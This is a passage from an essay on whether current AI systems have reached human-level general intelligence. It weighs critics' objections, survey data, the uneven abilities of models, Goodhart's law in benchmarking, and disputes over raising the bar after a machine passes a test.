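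Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related charge in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and his co-authors have weakened it to strong performance on tests. They have a point about the history. But the definition they cite, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, concerns an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which comes in degrees, so someone still has to say how much of it is human-level.

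They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one study, language models often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts. This doesn't quite support their conclusion, because the researchers found the difference by looking at behaviour in harder cases. It does show that a shallow test can miss a difference that a better test can find.

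Their evidence on what AI can do quickly became outdated. They dismissed AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly fast recombination of known techniques. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

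Other critics argue that we know too much about how language models work to treat them like people. Vannacci (2026) writes in *AI and the human mind* that a model's behaviour is sufficiently explained by the fact that engineers built it to predict text. On this view, establishing AGI would require evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for the behaviour. No machine could meet this standard, because every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would suggest that people are not intelligent either. We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it finds a proof. Leon Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says of such systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

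In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the comment to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Salvaggio is right about the assumption, but many philosophers hold it knowingly, so pointing it out does not refute them.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the best objection, also in a comment at Daily Nous. He begins with a look-up table, as Block did, but his main point is about evidence. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that something is a fruit. If we learned that many people were working hard to make convincing imitations, a quick look would no longer be enough, even though the fruit looked the same. Similarly, he argues, we can reasonably infer intelligence from a person's conversation but want more evidence from a machine whose makers trained it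 on human writing.

This answers the charge of bias, since we can ask more of machines without assuming that they cannot think. But wanting more evidence is different from refusing all of it. Someone suspicious of the fruit can cut it open or taste it, and we can similarly give a machine a longer and more varied test. Maudlin would not accept outward behaviour alone, however good, and on this point his position is as hard to test as Vannacci's.

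Executives disagree just as much. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman thought we were already slipping past human-level AGI, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026). All three sell AI or the chips it runs on, and they do not share a definition of AGI, so their verdicts add little evidence.

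### What 76% of researchers doubted

Sceptics often cite a survey that accompanied a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them from academia.

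The survey asked whether one route would lead to human-level AI, not whether AI had already reached that level. A researcher could be among the 76% and still expect AGI within a few years from some new method. Because there was no agreed definition of AGI, Chen and his co-authors could also be right under their broad definition while the 76% were right under a stricter one.

The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and embodiment, for example. The survey also predates the leading models and mathematical results of 2026. It shows that many academics were sceptical in early 2025, but we would need a new survey to find out how many still are.

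### What human tests take for granted

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gives a more general reason to doubt that passing a test shows human-level ability. His OECD chapter, *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, extends the worry about vocational exams to human tests in general, because they take for granted whatever all people can do. When a person passes a science exam, we can rely on their common sense as well as their knowledge of science, but when a machine passes, we can rely only on its knowledge of science, and perhaps not even on that if the questions are worded differently.

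Davis gives the example of a program that could describe what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but might fail to answer whether a watermelon can be folded. People find the watermelon question much easier. Exam writers order questions by how hard people find them, and that order may not indicate what is hard for a machine. Exams also seldom reward the answer "I don't know", though it is often the right answer at work.

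His argument still holds, though his examples date from when GPT-3 was a leading model and are now mostly of historical interest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models pass tests of whether they can follow another person's false beliefs, but small changes to the question can make them answer wrongly, and what they say does not always match what they do when they act as agents. As a shop manager, Luna repeatedly failed to tell an electrical cover from a coaster, an ability no examiner would think to test.

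Davis's argument counts most against exams, where someone has fixed the questions in advance for human candidates. It counts less against the coffee test and a long trial in a real job, because a machine that lacks some basic ability will eventually need it there. The Turing test falls in between, because interrogators can ask about folding a watermelon, but most never ask such questions.

### Famous proofs and ordinary projects

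Results from autumn 2026 show that AI can be much better at some tasks than at others. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at about the same time, completed 21% of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Even the best agent, from Anthropic, failed 141 of them.

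This comparison needs some care, because a human mathematician could not produce an animated film of a pair of earbuds either, and nobody would consider the mathematician less intelligent for it. The proof also came from thousands of agents working together, while each freelance project had one agent and a small budget. And software can check each step of a proof, so a system can try many ideas and find out which ones work, whereas no program can reliably predict whether a client will find a bathroom design ugly.

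In a more telling mistake from Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra reported a batch of blank answers as an important finding, when its own settings had caused them. Although the model could do research-level mathematics, it did not check why the answers were blank. We would expect a person with that ability to check, because people who can do difficult research usually have the habit of checking odd results.

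*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) calls this pattern "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes mixes insight and errors that few people would make within the same area. The paper treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues against measuring it on a single scale with the human level marked on it. If that is right, the question of whether a particular system has reached human level may have no answer, even when we know exactly what the system can do.

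One could reply that human abilities are uneven too. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence is mostly brittle expertise in particular fields, so a machine made of millions of specialised modules should count as generally intelligent. Nilsson's critics treated such a collection as a loophole, but this paper would accept it as a pass. The argument is a fair warning against standards that most people would fail. But a person whose job disappears can usually learn another one, while a collection of specialists can do that only if somebody adds a new specialist or one of them can learn.

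A machine therefore needs more tests than a person does. Davis recommends looking for its particular strengths and weaknesses instead of giving it a single score, and including both problems that look easy and problems that combine two skills.

### When a test becomes a target

A test can also lose its value because people try to pass it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Kearns describes how this happens to AI benchmarks. A model may have seen the questions during training, or a company may report only its best results. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score considerably, which suggests that the score doesn't measure only arithmetic.

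A pass is weaker evidence that a system is human-level when lesser systems pass more often. Suppose a human-level system would pass a certain test 80% of the time and a lesser system would pass 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is human-level by 16 (0.80/0.05). If developers learn to prepare lesser systems so that they pass 60% of the time under the same rules, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.3 (0.80/0.60).

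The Turing test has probably been affected less by this than benchmarks have. Companies generally want their chatbots to admit to being AI, so they have little commercial reason to train them to pass. Most preparation for the test has gone into persona prompts. That could change now that *HAL* has given developers a list of human traits to train for.

The harm from training for a test depends on how far passing it falls short of what we want. A robot trained only to make coffee may pass Hall's test without being the general machine its developer hoped for. But a system successfully trained for every job on Nilsson's list can do all those jobs. Training for the test therefore does much less damage if we take a pass to show that the machine can fill a role than if we take it as a sign of general intelligence.

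### Raising the bar after a pass

Each time a machine passes a test, somebody says the test was too easy, and somebody else accuses them of changing the standard after the fact. Whether the accusation is fair depends partly on what the test was for. The terms of a bet have to stay the same even if they turn out to be silly, so Kurzweil should win his bet with Kapor if a computer meets the conditions they agreed on. But it would be a mistake for researchers to keep using a measure after learning that it is faulty.

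Chess is the clearest case of a fair correction, because Deep Blue showed that a system without human-level intelligence could pass. Such systems later passed tests of Winograd questions too.

Another reason it was fair for critics to reject Eugene Goostman's pass is that the organisers had set too low a standard. The critics were returning to the earlier standard rather than demanding a stricter one.

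Changing the standard after a machine passes a test looks more like evasion when the critic cannot point to anything learned from the pass, or asks of machines what we would never ask of people. Chen and his co-authors complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, standards that nearly everyone would fail. They are right that this cannot be the standard for human-level intelligence, though an employer may reasonably want a machine that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Vannacci's requirement is worse, because no result could satisfy it.

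Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of lowering the standard for human-level AI. Altman's standard, a "median human" who can learn to be a doctor, is more demanding than a five-minute chat. People who call today's systems human-level should say which abilities they are leaving out and why, and people who disagree should say what is missing.

It can be hard to judge why someone demands a longer Turing test. Harnad asked for a lifetime of letters indistinguishable from a person's long before any machine had won a serious game, so he has not raised his standard. Someone who accepted five minutes until GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, and then asked for an hour, might have a good reason, such as the clues that GPTZero found in the same conversations, or might just dislike the result. The simplest way to tell is to ask them to fix the length, the interrogators and the pass mark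 before the next model takes the test, as Kapor did 27 years ahead of his deadline.
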